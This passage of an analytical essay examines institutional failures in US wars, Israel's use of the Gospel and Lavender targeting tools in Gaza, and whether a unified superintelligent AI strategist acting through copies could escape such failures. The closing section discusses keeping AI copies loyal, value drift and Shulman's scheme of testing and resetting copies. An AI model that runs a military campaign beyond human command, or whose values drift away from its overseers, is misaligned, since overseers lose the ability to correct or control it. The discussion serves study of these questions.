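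The Americans had also weakened their ally. In the 1950s their advisers prepared for a repeat of the Korean War and organised some 140,000 South Vietnamese into conventional divisions. Wohlstetter argues that this gave the divisions' commanders independent political power and made a coup more likely. It also made President Ngo Dinh Diem, already suspicious, even less willing to delegate. Part of the weakness in Saigon thus came from an American institutional habit, and an army that understood the threat better might have avoided it.

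Politics in Washington also limited policy, though historians disagree about how much. Betts thinks Johnson chose a middle course because he feared attacks from the right if he withdrew and from the left if he escalated, and because a full-scale war would have endangered his domestic programme. Rose, in *How Vietnam Really Ended*, argues that the White House had considerable freedom at home and was limited mainly by what it could achieve abroad. If Rose is right, a president with unlimited public support would still have struggled to find a policy that worked.

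### Bombs and countermeasures

The enemy was also learning, but institutional explanations tend to treat the war as a fixed problem that a better army would have solved. Roadside bombs in Afghanistan are a good test of these explanations, because the Americans knew the threat was serious and created a well-funded organisation to deal with it.

*Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017) uses military records of 94,679 incidents between 2006 and 2014. A bomb exploded in 36,681 of them, soldiers neutralised one in 43,420, and the rest were discoveries of hidden weapons. About 46 percent of the planted bombs in the records therefore exploded. The United States was spending roughly $4 billion a year on research into countering these bombs, which cost from $5 to a few hundred dollars each. Yet the share that exploded was about the same in 2014 as in 2006, and a bomb that did explode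 was just as likely to hurt coalition soldiers. The casualty rate among Afghan forces rose slightly.

The insurgents kept up by watching what the soldiers did. When vehicles began pushing heavy rollers ahead of them to set off bombs early, the insurgents rearranged the bombs to explode under the vehicle behind the roller. The Pentagon spent $2.3 billion on a device to jam radio triggers, and the insurgents changed triggers. A countermeasure protects soldiers at first, but the enemy can see it in use and learn to work around it.

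Trebbi and colleagues describe the contest with a simple formula. If *A* is the insurgents' ability to attack and *D* is the soldiers' ability to defend, the chance that a bomb succeeds is

*A* / (*A* + *D*).

The chance of a bomb succeeding stays the same if both sides' abilities double, but if only the insurgents' ability had doubled, a success rate of 46 percent would have risen to 63 percent. The paper therefore does not conclude that the $4 billion a year was wasted, because the money may have saved many lives by stopping the bombs from becoming more effective.

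The records omit bombs that neither exploded nor were noticed, and the study cannot show what a faster American effort would have achieved. Perhaps an organisation that produced countermeasures in weeks rather than months would have stayed ahead. Still, the army recognised its problem, reported it in detail and kept changing its methods, and after eight years it was no better off by this measure.

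### When quiet was a tactic

The insurgents could also affect what the Americans learned, even if everyone on the American side reported honestly. From 2011 the NATO-led coalition handed responsibility for security to Afghan forces, one group of districts after another. Coalition troops usually left later, when their bases closed. Fetzer, Souza and colleagues (2020), in *Security Transitions*, compared districts that had begun the handover with those that had not. Violence fell sharply when Afghan forces took over, then surged once the foreign troops had left.

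Troops might have left the calmest places first, which would distort the comparison. Fetzer and colleagues therefore used each district's travel distance from ten large airfields through which the coalition shipped its equipment home. This distance affected when bases closed for reasons largely unrelated to local fighting, but the researchers also had to account for differences between remote and well-connected districts.

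Their explanation is that the Taliban deliberately held back. A weak Taliban would have attacked less because it could not do more, but a strong one also had reason to attack less, to encourage the foreigners to leave. Suppose a commander thinks the local Taliban are equally likely to be weak or strong, and knows that a weak group would always stay quiet. If a strong group would stay quiet only half the time, a quiet month should raise his estimate that they are weak from 50 to 67 percent. If a strong group would also always stay quiet, his estimate should remain at 50 percent.

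The Pentagon took the early decline as a sign of success. In NATO's surveys of about 370,000 Afghans between 2008 and 2016, perceptions of security and opinions of the Afghan forces also improved during the handover. The incident counts and the survey answers could both be accurate and still mislead analysts about what would happen next. Better incentives for the officers who compiled them would not have helped. Analysts needed other evidence of the Taliban's strength, such as whether they were still recruiting and collecting taxes.

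Fetzer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct test of whether the Taliban lay low deliberately, but they checked the main alternative explanation, that Afghan and foreign troops were more effective together than either was alone, and found no evidence for it. They also suggest that announcing a timetable for withdrawal helped the Taliban plan. That announcement was a policy choice, and voters in the countries that sent troops heavily influenced it.

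### Vietnam without its failings

In Vietnam, the change most likely to have mattered would have come before 1965, as Komer thought. American advisers would have trained police and village militia in the 1950s instead of building an army to stop an invasion. The insurgents would have found fewer unprotected villages, Saigon would have had fewer generals strong enough to overthrow the government, and the crisis that brought in American combat troops might never have happened.

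Three other things would have had to go right. Diem would have had to accept a programme that gave power to local officials, which he was reluctant to do. The programme would have had to work. South Vietnam would then have had to survive the response from Hanoi, which had decided in 1959 to unify the country by force and began sending regular units south in 1964. As an illustration, if each step had an even chance, the chance of all three would be one in eight, so a sensible reform can still be unlikely to change the result. The preparations for an invasion also look less foolish given that the war ended with one in 1975.

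Sound institutions might also have helped indirectly, through American politics. If the Army had protected villages from 1965, as the Marines did, and far fewer Americans had died, Congress might not have ended American bombing in Indochina in August 1973 or cut aid to Saigon the next year. The bombers that helped stop the 1972 offensive might then have returned in 1975, which could have saved South Vietnam for a time. But the 1973 peace agreement left North Vietnamese troops in the South, so Saigon would have needed the bombers again whenever Hanoi rebuilt its army.

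### Iraq in 2003 and 2004

Fixing an institutional failing would have been more likely to change the result in Iraq than in the other wars. In May 2003 the Americans governed the country themselves, so they did not have to persuade an ally, and the insurgents were not yet well organised. If one person had been in charge of both the occupation and the troops, the order dissolving the Iraqi army might never have gone out. Some units might then have come back to guard streets and weapons depots, and fewer trained men would have had a reason to join the insurgency.

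It is uncertain how much this would have reduced the violence, since nobody has established how many insurgents took up arms because of the order. The stipends for former soldiers did not stop the insurgency, and many Sunnis had other grievances, including the ban on senior members of Saddam Hussein's party. They were also going to lose power in any election, because Iraq had a Shia majority. Bremer may also have been right that the old officers would have alarmed the Shia.

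The Army could also have learned sooner. When the Albu Nimr tribe offered to fight al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2004, the Americans had almost no troops to protect it. If units had already been living in the towns, as they were from 2007, that alliance might have survived and spread before the worst of the civil war. The main doubt is whether enough Sunnis would have followed the tribe's example in 2004, before Shia militias had begun to drive them out of Baghdad.

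If the United States had kept the Iraqi army intact and allied with the tribes earlier, the war could plausibly have been much smaller, and al-Qaeda in Iraq might have been too weak to return as the Islamic State. But Iraq would still have had a government led by Shia parties with ties to Iran, and the weapons that were the original reason for invading would still not have existed.

### Afghanistan

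Atlantic Council's *The six strategic mistakes that led to US defeat in Afghanistan* (2026) presents the defeat as more a result of American decisions than an inevitability. Even if that is true, it doesn't necessarily support the institutional explanation, because leaders can make bad decisions in a well-run organisation. In December 2001, for example, some Taliban leaders were discussing surrender with Hamid Karzai, the incoming head of government, and Donald Rumsfeld ruled out a deal that would have let their leader, Mullah Omar, live freely. A settlement then might have prevented much of the later insurgency. Short tours and careerist reporting had nothing to do with Rumsfeld's decision, since the war was only two months old.

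SIGAR doubts that better staffing would have changed the outcome, and says that better training would not have guaranteed success either, because some of the goals were probably unachievable. The United States was trying to rebuild large parts of Afghan society along Western lines. SIGAR also thinks that short tours may have been unavoidable while politicians kept setting deadlines that ignored conditions in the country. If so, lengthening the tours would not have removed the deadlines, which would have kept producing hurried projects.

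The most plausible institutional change would have been to build a simpler Afghan army that could supply itself and repair its own equipment. Its American trainers built it to fight as they did, with aircraft, contractors and a steady supply of parts. Jordan Kane, a former SIGAR analyst quoted in TRT World's *What Afghanistan reveals about America’s unfinished wars*, says that security took 60 percent of reconstruction spending and that 91 percent of that went to sustaining the Afghan forces (about 55 percent of the total). A simpler army might have kept fighting after the contractors left in 2021. The government could then have lasted for some years, as the one the Soviets left behind did, and perhaps bargained for a share of power. But the Taliban would still have had Pakistan to retreat to, and Kabul would still have needed foreign money to pay its soldiers.

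## Did AI targeting remove or reproduce these failures in Gaza?

If short tours and careerist reporting caused much of the trouble in the American wars, an army that gave part of its intelligence work to algorithms should have had less of it, because software has no tours of duty or career. Israel's war in Gaza is the best-documented test so far. On 7 October 2023 Hamas led an attack on southern Israel in which the attackers killed around 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. In the bombing that followed, the Israeli military used a tool called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to look for buildings and other objects that armed groups might be using, and another called Lavender to look for the groups' members.

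Gaza is a limited test of whether AI targeting removes or reproduces these failures, because neither tool plans a campaign. Both sort data for officers who work under the pressures of their organisation.

### From data to a strike

*Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, describes how the Israeli military used to compile targets by hand. The military kept a "target bank", a list of places and people it might attack, with precise coordinates. An analyst needed at least two independent sources to add an entry, which a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to approve.

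The Gospel speeds up the search for targets. It runs hundreds of predictive algorithms over a central store of intelligence that includes intercepted messages, satellite images and social media. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried rockets. A former officer told Dwoskin that such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. The system produces suggestions, such as the coordinates of a possible tunnel. An analyst examines each one, and a senior officer decides whether to add it to the target bank.

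According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, engineers gave the Lavender software data on known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned what those people had in common and then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses could raise a person's score. Officers chose the score above which a person became a possible target.

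The military then used a program called "Where's Daddy?" to track people on the list and alert an officer when one of them entered his family's home. Other software estimated how many civilians were nearby, partly from the phones connecting to local cell towers. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the military's digital tools used faulty data and inexact approximations. A commander made the final decision to bomb and was supposed to weigh the military gain against the expected harm to civilians.

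### What the military confirms and denies

The military describes both tools in an online article, IDF (2024), updated in October 2026. It confirms that it first used the Gospel in an operation in 2021 and that the tool suggests objects for analysts to investigate. It calls Lavender a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups. It denies that either tool selects targets, that Lavender is a list of people the military may attack, and that the military approved strikes by category without assessing each one.

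In a reply to The Guardian, the IDF went further and denied using any AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, of which +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides. The speaker, who headed the AI centre in Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, described a system that learned the features of known militants and rated other Palestinians by their similarity to them. He said it had helped to find Hamas missile commanders in 2021. His staff ranked the results and set a threshold, he said, though people made the final decisions. Three people also told Dwoskin that Lavender scored how likely a person was to be a militant. The scoring is therefore much better established than most of what reporters have published about these tools.

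The dispute over human review is harder to settle because the two sides are mostly describing different things. The military describes its procedures, which require a trained analyst to examine each suggestion independently and an authorised officer to approve it. Unnamed officers describe what they and their colleagues did in the autumn of 2023. Both accounts could be accurate, since a rule against relying on Lavender alone does not establish how long an analyst spent on each name. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly consistent.

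Outsiders cannot check much of this. *Israel's Targeting AI*, an early paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, doubted that the Gospel was as sophisticated and independent as some reports implied. After the Lavender story, RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded that the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but cautioned that nobody could fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

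### Twenty seconds a name

Six intelligence officers who had served in the war told +972 Magazine that about two weeks in, analysts checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90 percent belonged to people affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers act on the list without looking at the underlying intelligence. A senior officer, B., said he spent about twenty seconds on each name, just long enough to check that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings.

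At its peak the list had 37,000 names. If 10 percent were wrong, the software had marked 3,700 people by mistake. At twenty seconds per name, one officer could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

Both results have limits. The list grew and shrank with the threshold, and the twenty seconds is one officer's account of his own work. The 3,700 is not a death toll, because the army did not bomb everyone on the list. The error rate came from a sample. If the analysts checked 300 names, chance alone means the true rate could have been about 7 to 13 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

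The error rate was probably higher when the list was longest. B. said that when officers lowered the threshold, the software began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. Israel estimated at the time that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Even if Lavender had found all of them, a list of 37,000 would have included 7,000 other people, or 19 percent. Some of those would have belonged to Islamic Jihad, and the estimate of 30,000 was itself rough, so this doesn't prove that the error rate had doubled. But the 90 percent accuracy found in one sample does not necessarily apply to every later version of the list.

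Other officers described more careful reviews. Dwoskin reports that vetting a target took from three minutes to five hours. The military had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without confirming the prediction.

A thorough review of the whole list, at five hours a name, would have taken 185,000 hours. Dwoskin writes that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If each had worked twelve hours a day on nothing else, they would have finished in about 51 days. They had other work, and many of the people on the list would have moved in the meantime. Still, the estimate suggests that the number of names alone did not make careful review impossible, and that the short checks were a decision about how fast to bomb.

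A twenty-second check could not catch the mistake that B. thought was most common. A Hamas member would give his phone to his son, his older brother or another man, and the army would then bomb that man in his home with his family. Listening for a male voice would reveal that a wife had the phone, but not that a brother did.

Supporters of the tools can fairly ask how many mistakes people would have made without them, but no published figure gives the error rate for targets that Israeli analysts compiled by hand. B. defended Lavender on these grounds, saying he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a reasonable point about judgement under stress, but his remark that the machine's coldness "made it easier" is less reassuring. In one of the few comparisons with human work, an internal audit found that a language-processing tool was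 less accurate than a human officer.

### "Bring us more targets"

The Israeli military has often used the number of targets as evidence that its tools work. Aviv Kochavi, its former chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced as many as 100 in a day during the fighting of May 2021. Business Insider reports that the military attacked half of them. These figures imply a 730-fold rise in daily output, but the 50 a year must refer to a narrower kind of target or to routine peacetime work, because Israel struck more than 5,000 targets in Gaza in 51 days in 2014.

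The number of strikes is a better guide. The totals for Israel's earlier operations in Gaza, collected in +972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation *‘A mass assassination factory’*, average about 155 targets a day in the war that began in 2008, 188 in 2012, between 103 and 122 in 2014, and 136 in 2021. In the first 35 days of the 2023 war, Israel struck 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. The military does not claim that the Gospel found all of these. Many would already have been on its lists, and others were gunmen and rocket crews whom soldiers spotted during the fighting.

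Officers who served in Israel's earlier operations say the air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021, when it was attacking 100 to 200 a day. It began to run out again in 2023. Common Dreams, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the air force "raced through" a carefully vetted database of hundreds of militants and sites, then pressed the military to find thousands more. Two people told Dwoskin that the Gospel refilled the target bank and let the campaign continue without a break. Target shortages had slowed earlier campaigns, intentionally or not, and the software removed that limit.

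People who worked on targets describe pressure to produce more of them at the expense of checking each one. A member of the military's target division told +972 Magazine that the staff worked like a factory, had no time to examine a target in depth, and believed their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. B. said officers shouted at his team to bring more targets, and that on days without enough of them the army attacked people with lower scores. Another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone of his rank to have made alone.

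The limits on civilian deaths also changed. These officers said the army had previously allowed no civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking militant. B. recalled that the limit was fifteen in the first week of the war, then dropped to five, and later rose again. The limit of five made attacks difficult, B. said, because a family at home was often larger than that. The New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports an order that let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. The military denies the allegations, according to Ynetnews' *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*.

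A high limit on civilian deaths per strike makes an inaccurate target list more dangerous. Suppose the limit is fifteen, and an army bombs 100 homes from a list that is 10 percent wrong. In ten of those homes, the man on the list is not a militant. These ten strikes could kill the men and up to 150 other people for no military gain, without any officer exceeding the limit.

### Targets and bodies

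The number of targets looks rather like the body count in Vietnam, but the body count was at least meant to measure harm to the enemy, while the number of targets measures how much an army has found to attack. A lieutenant who wanted a higher body count had to exaggerate or send men to search for corpses, whereas an officer using Lavender could get more targets without lying, by lowering a threshold.

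There is less evidence about who benefited. Staff in the target division felt that their superiors judged them by output, but nobody has shown that officers who produced more targets won promotion. Senior commanders had their own reasons to want large numbers of targets. One source told +972 Magazine that the commanders knew they had failed on 7 October and wanted to give the public an image of victory. The military also publicised its totals, announcing that it had struck 11,000 targets by 1 November, more than 12,000 by 2 November and 15,000 by 10 November.

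Checking was weak in both wars. The New York Times found that the Israeli military routinely failed to review the harm to civilians after strikes in Gaza. Officers who don't learn which strikes hit the wrong house cannot correct the target list. Reports to senior commanders also did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, and a former senior official told Dwoskin that even the people who wrote the reports may not have known. American generals in Vietnam could discount reports from a division commander they distrusted, but an Israeli general could not discount a finding from a doubtful algorithm if he did not know its source.

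The old kind of body count also persisted. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May, while Israeli leaders had publicly claimed as many as 20,000. The military said the report's figures were incorrect, and a list of names would miss unidentified fighters. Even so, a force with this much data on Gaza's people apparently had two very different totals for the enemy dead.

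### Which came first, the policy or the software?

The timing suggests that the policy came first. Kingsley reports that the military issued the 20-civilian order at 1 p.m. on 7 October, a few hours after the attack began. Two days later its spokesman said that the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy". By the military's figures, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were what it calls "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that these strikes were meant to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas, though the military insists that each building contained a legitimate target. Israel had bombed such buildings in 2014, 2018 and 2021. The army began to accept Lavender's list wholesale only about two weeks into the war.

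But Israel had also spent years building the capacity for such a campaign. The military opened its target centre in 2019. Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in 2021, had written a book under a pen name calling for a machine that could produce thousands of targets in wartime. He described people as a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. After investing in faster targeting, the military was likely to use the extra capacity when a war began.

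One important decision probably depended on the software. After 7 October the army began to allow the bombing of any member of Hamas's military wing at home, whatever his rank. It had previously done this only to senior commanders, and each case took an officer a long time to prepare. B. said Israel did not routinely track junior members before the war, so it did not know who they were. Without an automated list, the army could have announced the same policy but could not have carried it out on a similar scale. It might have bombed less, or used even cruder ways of choosing targets.

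The officers disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior members lasted. One, E., said it happened only in the first week or two. Another said tens of thousands of people went into the tracking system a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. E.'s version also fits poorly with the claim that the army approved Lavender's list two weeks into the war. The practice had ended by April 2024. The officers attributed this to American pressure, a need to save bombs in case of a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, and the destruction of most of the homes. None of them said it stopped because the army had discovered too many mistakes.

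The software therefore seems to have helped people carry out a policy they had already chosen, and take it much further than they otherwise could have. Commanders pressed for more targets, and the software gave their subordinates an easy way to supply them.

### Better sharing, fewer warnings

The Israeli reforms did fix one of the Americans' problems. In the 2006 war in Lebanon, Israeli intelligence units seldom shared what they knew with soldiers in the field, so the military put its intelligence into a single database, which its staff call "the pool". Soldiers could later search it with an app. *Seek and destroy*, a Ynetnews report from the first weeks of the war, describes how a sensor detected a Hamas anti-tank team preparing to fire at Israeli troops, and the target centre dealt with it within six minutes. The data also stay in the pool when an analyst leaves, whereas American battalions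 in Afghanistan usually lost files when their analysts left.

Some of Unit 8200's knowledge was held by its staff rather than in a database. By October 2023, Dwoskin reports, 60 percent of its staff worked in engineering and technical jobs, twice the share of a decade earlier. Its leaders had cut Arabic specialists and closed some groups that did not work on data mining. An audit found that some of the software misinterpreted Arabic slang. Hamas members often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the system could not distinguish the two meanings.

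Low-level analysts had once been free to bypass their superiors and warn senior commanders. Former officers told Dwoskin that this custom weakened as the unit turned to technology. Before the attack, an experienced analyst found Hamas's plans for breaking through the border, but she could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. Two former senior commanders think the focus on AI was a significant reason Israel was taken by surprise.

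Dwoskin's informants may be blaming technology for a mistake that people would have made anyway. Many Israeli leaders believed before the attack that Hamas did not want a major war, and they could have dismissed a warning from any source. Some of the informants had also opposed Sariel's changes from the beginning. Still, Israeli intelligence failed to prevent an attack from one of the most closely watched places in the world, even though one of its own analysts had found the plan.

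After the attack the military collected and processed even more data. By March 2024 its use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times higher than before the war, according to internal company data obtained by the Associated Press and published by Fortune (2025). The data it stored on Microsoft's servers doubled by July, to more than 13.6 petabytes. The military's head of information technology credited AI with "very significant operational effectiveness". The figures for use and storage can't confirm that, because an army may process more data when the data are helping or when it hasn't found what it is looking for.

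### What the campaign achieved

Israel's government said it would destroy Hamas's military and governing power, bring back the hostages and ensure that Gaza could not threaten Israel again. In the early weeks, the number of strikes was a poor guide to progress towards any of these goals. By late November 2023 the military had struck at least 15,000 targets and estimated that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 militants. That is five to fifteen targets for each militant killed, although many strikes were meant to destroy tunnels, launchers and weapons. Gaza's Hamas-run authorities put the total death toll at 14,800.

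Over the next two years Israel inflicted a heavy military defeat on Hamas, killing most of its senior commanders, wrecking much of its tunnel network and nearly ending its rocket fire. Hamas's leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, died in October 2024 after an Israeli patrol in Rafah ran into him by chance and fought him without knowing who he was. Negotiated exchanges freed most of the hostages who returned alive, and military operations rescued eight. Israel's government says its military pressure made Hamas negotiate, which is plausible, but the bombing also endangered the hostages.

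When a ceasefire began in October 2025, Hamas still had its weapons and was policing much of the territory that Israeli troops did not hold. By then the Gaza health ministry had counted more than 67,000 dead. The campaign had only partly achieved the Israeli government's aims. It greatly weakened Hamas as an army but did not remove it as an armed movement, and it left Gaza's future unsettled. Nobody can say how much of this was due to the Gospel or Lavender, because Israel also sent in large ground forces and the mass strikes on junior Hamas members lasted only a short time.

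Supplying targets faster did little to curb Hamas's recruitment. Enemy recruitment had also defeated the strategy of attrition in Vietnam. In January 2025 Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, said that Hamas had recruited almost as many new fighters as it had lost. B., who had approved many of the strikes, thought the campaign had made Israel safer for a time. But he expected that in ten years Hamas would find it much easier to recruit from the bereaved families, which already included nearly every family in Gaza.

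## Which of these failures would a single superintelligent strategist escape?

In Gaza the software sorted data and officers ran the war, so the officers' haste affected everything the software produced. A superintelligent strategist might not depend on officers at all. Whether it would then escape the failings of the American armies depends on what "an AI strategist" means, because the phrase can describe at least three arrangements:

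1. The unified strategist runs the whole campaign, acting through copies that share its goals.
2. Several AI systems share the campaign. They come from different developers or have different goals.
3. An AI advises human commanders, who still make the decisions.

The argument for escape is strongest for the unified strategist, and its best-known authors mostly have something like that in mind.

### What copies would not need

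In an influential passage of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), reprinted as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that software can be copied with everything it has learned, while every human starts life knowing nothing. A billion copies of a program could synchronise their databases, so that each had whatever information any of them had learned in the past hour. A "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would also avoid the conflicts of purpose that trouble large human groups.

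Such a strategist would have no tours of duty. If the enemy destroyed the computer running one copy, another could take over with everything learned up to the last synchronisation. In the earlier handover example, an army that passed on 80 percent of its knowledge levelled off at five tours' worth of learning. At 99 percent it would level off at a hundred tours' worth, and at 100 percent its knowledge would keep growing.

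The copies would not be competing for promotion either. Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The real Pichai learns about his company from filtered reports and dashboards. The central AI could learn from everything its copies had seen, and the copies would have no private interests to serve when they reported to it. They would therefore avoid what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which a worker's aims differ from his employer's.

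Human organisations have to reward their members for loyalty. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) studied how an organisation's head could design rewards that lead self-interested members to act as a team. Copies of a superintelligent strategist that already shared the head's goals would not need these rewards.

The same reasoning applies to rivalry between services. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, notes that small interest groups inside a human organisation can take over its goals, and that members of a large group tend to leave the work to others. Minds without self-interest could cooperate without enforcement. A copy of the strategist directing aircraft from a carrier off North Vietnam would have had no reason to withhold a target from another copy in Thailand, because neither would have had a budget to defend.

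Hardly any of these advantages requires superior intelligence. Patel says that the ones he describes have nothing to do with raw IQ. They come from being software, so an AI no more intelligent than a good colonel could have them. The institutional reply may therefore show that copied minds would make a formidable army without showing much about what intelligence can do.

The argument is also untested. Patel gives his picture only a 25 percent chance of being roughly right. Sotala says that most of the cooperative advantages depend on digital minds being easy to understand and modify. Copies with identical code can also have conflicting aims. If each copy's goal is "secure my district", the copies in Helmand and Kandahar will compete for the same helicopters. A thousand copies of an ambitious general might all compete for the top job. The escape argument works only if developers build copies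 that all pursue the same result for the whole campaign.

### Same goals, different information

Even copies with identical goals can fail to coordinate, a problem economists have studied. Marschak began this work in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), with encouragement from the US Office of Naval Research, and developed it with Roy Radner in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). Radner (2018) defines a team as a group of decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. Nobody in such a team lies or seeks promotion, so any losses must have other causes.

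Suppose two copies of a strategist each have to choose a number as close as possible to *x* + *y*. The first copy sees only *x* and the second sees only *y*. The two signals are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Each copy's loss is the square of its error.

The first copy's best choice is *x*, because its best guess about *y* is zero. Its expected loss is the variance of *y*, which is 1. The second copy is in the same position, so the total expected loss is 2. If the copies exchange their signals, both choose *x* + *y* and the loss is 0. If the link works only 90 percent of the time, the expected loss is 0.2.

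However intelligent the copies in this example were, they would still lose 2 without messages. Intelligence would help if the signals were related. With a correlation of 0.8, a copy that understood the relationship could predict much of what the other saw, and the total loss without messages would fall to 0.72 (2 × (1 − 0.8²)). A clever strategist would probably notice many such relationships that a human staff missed, but it could not infer a fact unrelated to anything it had seen.

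Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, analyzes a case that looks more like logistics. Several managers each hold a different resource and know only their own supply, and the joint product needs equal amounts of every resource. Arrow proves that the best rule is for each manager to contribute everything he has, up to the same fixed ceiling.

Suppose one copy runs a depot with trucks and another runs a depot with drivers. A truck with a driver delivers one load to the front, while a truck or driver kept back does other work worth 0.3 of a load. Each depot has anything from 0 to 100 available, with every amount equally likely. If the copies can talk, each sends the smaller of the two supplies, and the average gain over keeping everything back is 13.3 loads. If they cannot talk, the best possible plan, found by Arrow's method, is for each to send whatever it has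 up to a ceiling of 40. The average gain is then 6.9 loads, about half as much.

Copies of a unified strategist could usually communicate with each other, and far faster than an American headquarters could. At the speed of light, a message can cross half the world in about a fifteenth of a second, a negligible delay against a human enemy. The links are more likely to fail because the enemy jams them or because a copy must stay silent to avoid being found. Copies may also have to decide before they finish exchanging messages. Groves and Radner (1972) point out in *Allocation of Resources in a Team* that the usual models let the exchange run to completion, and they study what happens when team members must decide sooner.

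Finding the best rules can also be hard in itself. Radner showed that simple linear rules are optimal when the uncertainties follow normal distributions and losses are squared errors. But *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case exactly without computing time growing enormously with the problem's size. This seems a minor limit in practice, because a superintelligence would probably find good approximations and an army rarely needs the exact optimum.

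Missing information is a more serious problem. Suppose we add to the first example a third quantity, *z*, also with a variance of 1, that neither copy can see, and both copies now have to match *x* + *y* + *z*. Even with perfect communication, their total loss is still 2, because neither can learn *z* from the other. In Vietnam, *z* might have been what the people of a hamlet would do once the Americans had left.

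### A thousand copies of one mistake

Copies of a single strategist think alike, which helps them coordinate but makes them poor at checking one another. If a thousand independent analysts estimate the size of an insurgency, most of their errors cancel out in the average. If the analysts are copies, they may all make the same error, and averaging won't remove it.

Suppose each estimate has an error variance of 1, and any two errors have a correlation of *r*. The average of *n* estimates then has an error variance of

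*r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*.

With a correlation of 0.5 and a thousand copies, this comes to 0.5005, about the same as the 0.5 that two independent analysts would achieve. At a correlation of 0.9, a thousand copies would barely improve on one.

The danger is greater if someone mistakes agreement among the copies for confirmation. An officer may be reassured to read the same assessment from forty districts, but copies with the same blind spot would all have written it whether or not it was true. An enemy who learns to deceive one copy can also deceive the rest.

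Whether sameness helps depends on the task. Prat's *How Homogeneous Should a Team Be?* (1998) uses team theory to show that an organisation does best to hire people with identical backgrounds when each member's action is worth more if the others act in the same way. This roughly describes aircraft over the same target, but not the five districts in the earlier example, which are each looking for a method that works.

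A unified strategist could respond by making its copies different, for example by training some on other data or assigning some to attack the prevailing view. It would then have to reconcile their disagreements, as a human headquarters does, though without anyone's career depending on the result. Once it noticed a mistake, it could correct every copy at once, a large advantage over the US Army, which had to retrain thousands of officers, many of whom disagreed with the correction.

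Greater intelligence should make errors rarer, but copies of the strategist would still share the ones that remain. Those errors would also be the hardest to detect, because every copy would have missed them.

### Keeping copies loyal

Copies that start with the same goals may develop different ones if they keep learning. A copy that has spent a year negotiating with village elders may come to have different priorities from one that has spent the year hunting bomb-makers.

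Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes a remedy that relies on emulations, which would be software reproductions of particular human brains. An organisation could save one emulation's state, test its loyalties exhaustively, and make any number of copies from it. Each copy would work for a short time before a fresh copy of the same saved state replaced it. Shulman thinks a government could use this method to staff its whole army and bureaucracy with officials whose values never drifted.

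This amounts to a very short tour of duty, and as with the tours in Vietnam, the replacement knows nothing that its predecessor learned about the district. Shulman notes that an organisation could save a new state after a copy has learned something useful. But the new state would also preserve any change in values that came with the learning, so the organisation would have to test the copy's loyalty again.

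The strategist could instead keep its copies' values fixed and have them leave notes. A fresh copy would read its predecessor's files, which many American units did not do, and would have no wish to prove its own way better. The notes would still omit whatever the writer didn't think worth recording. The synchronisation that Bostrom describes would preserve more because it transfers memories directly, but it might also transfer a change in values.

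Robin Hanson, an economist who has written at length about emulations, disputes Shulman's view in *Shulman On Superorgs*, published on Overcoming Bias. He doubts that a large mind's values sit in a separate file that its owner can copy and protect. When parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. Copies that have adapted to different jobs may also be impossible to merge again. A strategist could avoid this by using one standard version everywhere, but the version that does best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

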